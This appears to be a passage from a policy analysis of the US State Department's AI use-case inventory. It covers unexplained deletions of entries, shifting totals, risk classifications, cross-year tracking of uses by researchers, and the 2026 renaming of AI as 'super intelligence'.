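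A reviewer with a good set of outside evidence could estimate how many uses were missing. Suppose, hypothetically, that State's inventory has 60 entries. A reviewer searches contracts, speeches and privacy assessments, finds 20 uses that belong in the inventory, and sees that 15 of them are there. The inventory has then captured 75 percent of the sample. If it captured the same share of all uses, the total would be:

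60 × 20 / 15 = 80

About 20 uses would be missing, though the reviewer would first have to exclude any that the department could lawfully withhold, perhaps including the declassification model. The estimate would probably be too low, because officials tend to talk about the tools they are proud of, and their offices are most likely to report those same tools. A small experiment at one embassy could easily be missing from both the speeches and the inventory.

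## What changed from one version to the next

In spring 2024, the State Department removed nine entries from its public inventory page, outside the yearly schedule and without giving a reason. A review of a single list would not show these removals, but comparing versions can.

### The nine deletions

FedScoop identified all nine:

| Entry | Copies removed | The department's description |
|---|---|---|
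| Forecasting | 1 | Pilot that applied statistical models to COVID cases and to violent events in relation to tweets |
| Facebook Ad Test Optimization System | 1 | Collecting media clips from around the world |
| Global Audience Segmentation Framework | 1 | Analyzing embassies' reports on media clips |
| Machine-Learning Assisted Measurement and Evaluation of Public Outreach | 1 | Collecting and summarizing the department's own digital content |
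| Behavioral Analytics for Online Surveys Test | 2 of 2 | Pilot to learn more about sentiment in a country than survey answers alone show |
| Verified Imagery Pilot Project | 1 | Test of a service to confirm aid deliveries in conflict areas that staff could not reach |
| Search-term tool | 1 of 2 | Finding terms similar to a root word |
| Cable analysis | 1 of 2 | Reading and analyzing department cables |

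The last two uses stayed on the page because the department had listed each twice and removed only one copy. Six uses disappeared completely. If the page had 37 entries before the deletions, it covered 34 different uses and lost about one in six of them. The department also changed the bureau named in a few of the remaining entries.

Much of this looks like tidying. The department removed a duplicate entry, and it had told FedScoop the year before that it had closed the forecasting pilot. Under Executive Order 13960, the list is meant to cover current and planned uses, so a closed pilot arguably no longer belonged on it. The Facebook entry may have been a mistake from the start, since a system for testing advertisements would not normally collect media clips. The Transportation and Homeland Security departments had also changed their lists outside the annual schedule.

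The public still lost information. The survey pilot tried to find out more about people's views than they had chosen to report, and an inventory ought to disclose that kind of experiment. After the deletion, visitors to the page could not learn that the department had tried it or whether it had worked. It is unclear whether the department had stopped using the three media and outreach tools, renamed them or simply stopped listing them.

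About a week before the deletions, OMB had released draft guidance for the 2024 inventories. Under the draft, agencies "must not remove retired or decommissioned use cases" that they had listed before, and must mark them as no longer in use. The timing is awkward for the department, but the draft was not yet binding. OMB issued the final guidance, which included the ban, in August.

The department may have wanted to clear out old entries before the rule took effect, or somebody may have reread the page because of the draft. State did not answer FedScoop's questions, and OMB declined to comment on the removals. Careless record-keeping seems more likely than concealment because many of the nine were duplicates or pilots. A short note beside each retired entry would have made the reason clear. Because the final rule covered uses from earlier inventories, the department arguably should have restored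 the six in its 2024 submission and marked them as retired.

### Why the totals do not show growth or decline

The page shrank while the department's use of AI was growing. FedScoop noted that State's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, had recently announced an internal chatbot. The length of the list is a poor guide to how much AI the department uses, as the successive totals show:

| Version | State entries | What the total covers |
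|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022, as sent to OMB | 71 | Public and withheld uses, some research projects, and 15 entries later found not to be AI |
| Public page before the deletions | About 37 | Public entries, including duplicates |
| Public page after the deletions | 28 | Public entries |
| OMB's 2023 consolidated inventory | 31 | GAO's count |
| OMB's 2024 consolidated inventory, January 23, 2025 | 51 | Public entries under the 2024 definition |

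Many of the 71 uses did not belong on a public list, so the drop to about 37 does not mean that State gave up about 34 of them.

The rise from 31 to 51 is a fairer comparison because both totals come from OMB's consolidated files. In GAO's breakdown, generative AI accounts for 17 of the 20 additional entries, while all other uses rose only from 30 to 33. Some of the growth in generative AI was real, as StateChat came into use in 2024. But many generative tools are commercial products, so part of the growth may only reflect the end of the exclusion for common commercial software.

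NASA's totals show how much reporting rules can change an agency's count. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, according to GAO, then 33 for 2023, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokesperson attributed the 2025 increase mainly to including research projects and said there had been no major change in actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. State's first inventory also contained research projects, so part of its later decline may come from leaving them out.

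The number of entries in OMB's consolidated inventory depends on the date of the file. It had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024, and 2,133 from 41 agencies by January 23, 2025. The Education, Justice and Transportation departments and the National Credit Union Administration were added between those dates and account for all 376 extra entries, so State's total was almost certainly 51 on both dates. The difference also explains two conflicting growth figures for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates growth of 105 percent from the December total, while FedScoop's figure of nearly 70 percent matches the January total.

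The totals also don't reflect how widely staff use each tool. By June 2026, StateChat had users at 98 percent of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. It could still count as one inventory entry, the same as a script used by a single analyst.

### No risky uses among the 51

State classified none of its 51 public uses in 2024 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Interior, Commerce, Education and Transportation departments also reported none in OMB's January file, and Veterans Affairs and Justice accounted for 269 of the 351 uses in these categories.

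Two entries from State's older public page illustrate the definition. Either may be missing from the 51, but both could affect individual employees.

The payroll tool helps process routine pay raises. A decision about a raise could well have a significant effect on the employee, but the AI only copies what somebody has already written on a form. That form is the principal basis for the raise, so leaving the tool out of the risky categories seems right.

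The planned fraud models, which would cover purchasing, property management and the vehicle fleet, are harder to classify because the department's summary fits uses that could be classified differently. If an alert leads an investigator to read the purchase records and interview the buyer before anyone acts, the records and the interview are the basis for the decision. But if a manager suspends an employee mainly because the model produced a high score, the score is a principal basis for a serious decision, and the same software is probably rights-impacting.

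Experts have criticized this test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. By that standard, the fraud models would clearly qualify, and several of State's tools for analyzing conflicts might too.

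An outsider cannot tell what officials do with a tool's output, or whether Graviss first considered any of the 51 uses risky and later changed his mind. The Bureau of Consular Affairs, which handles visas and passports, would be the most obvious place to look for rights-impacting AI at State, but it has no entries on the older page. It may have had no AI to report, or its tools may have been too sensitive to publish.

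The classification also determined how much the department had to disclose. Agencies had to answer questions on topics such as impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for uses in the risky categories. State's public list had no such uses, so the department did not have to publish those answers for any of its 51 uses.

### Following individual uses into 2025

The switch to a single high-impact category in 2025 raised the question of whether agencies would use the change to drop the label from risky systems. Das, Vashistha and colleagues tried to answer it in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (November 2026) by following individual uses through OMB's 2023, 2024 and 2025 files. They argue that each new inventory overwrites the last, much like a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over.

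Following a use was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, 704 entries in the 2025 file had none either, and agencies often renamed their tools. The researchers matched entries in three steps:

1. They linked entries with identical identifiers or titles, or with titles where one began with the other.
2. For the rest, they scored each possible pair on the similarity of title, description and bureau. A method called the Hungarian algorithm then proposed the best overall set of pairs.
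3. One researcher reviewed the high-scoring proposals and accepted them, rejected them or marked them as uncertain.

The second step chooses all the pairs together because the best match for one entry can leave another with a poor match. Suppose old entry A scores 0.8 with new entry X and 0.7 with Y, while old entry B scores 0.75 with X and 0.1 with Y. Taking the highest score first pairs A with X and leaves B with Y, for a total of 0.9. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.45, which is much more plausible overall.

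The method linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. Agencies had classified 272 of these as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, they classified 228 of the 272 as high-impact and moved the other 44, about one in six, out of the most scrutinized category. They put 16 of the 44 into a new group, which required a written justification, for uses they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. They classified the other 28 as "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of those.

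The written justifications were often no more informative. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in the new group.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reached a similar result with a simpler method, matching entries by agency and name. It found that 175 of the uses labeled risky in 2024, or 85 percent, were labeled high-impact in 2025, while 32 were not. Because the two results agree, the finding of Das and colleagues is less likely to depend on how they matched renamed entries. Neither analysis shows that the 2025 decisions were wrong, since some 2024 labels may have been too cautious.

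The main text of the November study does not discuss State, and none of the 272 uses can have been State's, because the department had no risky uses on its 2024 list. State could, however, have added a risk label in 2025. Of the 1,045 matched uses outside the risky categories in 2024, 902 became "not high-impact" in 2025. The study does not break down the other 143 by agency, so some could be State's.

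The study is more relevant to State's nine deletions. Das and colleagues did not assume that an unmatched entry was a discontinued use, because the agency might have renamed it, merged it with another or moved it between bureaus. They recommend giving entries permanent identifiers, logging changes and keeping retired entries visible. With these measures, anyone could have seen in 2024 which of State's missing entries were duplicates, closed pilots or still in use under another name.

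### The list after Graviss

Graviss left in February 2025, so his successors were responsible for the 2025 inventory. By mid-2026 the Center for Analytics, which had been part of the management office under Graviss, belonged to the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, according to MeriTalk.

OMB's 2025 consolidated inventory has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact. Neither Government Executive nor FedScoop gives State's total or its number of high-impact uses, but their figures set upper limits on both. The Justice Department had the fifth-largest inventory, with 314 entries, so State had at most 314. Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, which leaves 230 for all other agencies. FedScoop names Justice, Homeland Security and Energy as having the next most. If State ranked below all of them, it had at most 57, because four agencies with 58 each would have more than 230. It could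 easily have had far fewer, or none.

Some of State's 2025 entries went out of date almost at once. By early March 2026, State had removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from StateChat after President Trump told agencies to cancel Anthropic contracts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The replacement model's data ended in May 2024, whereas the earlier version had data from June 2025. OMB's file, last updated on April 14, lists 25 agency uses that name Claude, most of them from State and the Department of Health and Human Services. A reader could reasonably have concluded that State still used Claude, and would have had no way to know that the chatbot's information had become a year older.

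In autumn 2026 the department also changed its name for the technology. On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That day, an official in State's Bureau of International Organization Affairs told staff there to make the change in all documents and positions, according to Lee (2026), *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. An executive order that month extended the new wording to all departments and agencies, but some were still writing "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

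In October, a State Department cable applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The cable probably does not affect which uses the department must report, because the definition of AI comes from law. Past inventories should keep their wording because they are historical records, but new entries and the web page around them may use the new wording.

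Replacing "AI" with "superintelligence" would make the list harder to follow from year to year. The older page includes "AI Capabilities Embedded in SMART", the set of functions for handling cables. If the department changes that title, people searching for the old name will miss the new entry, and so will programs that look for identical titles. The new term could also mislead readers, since it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while these functions extract names and suggest who should receive a cable.
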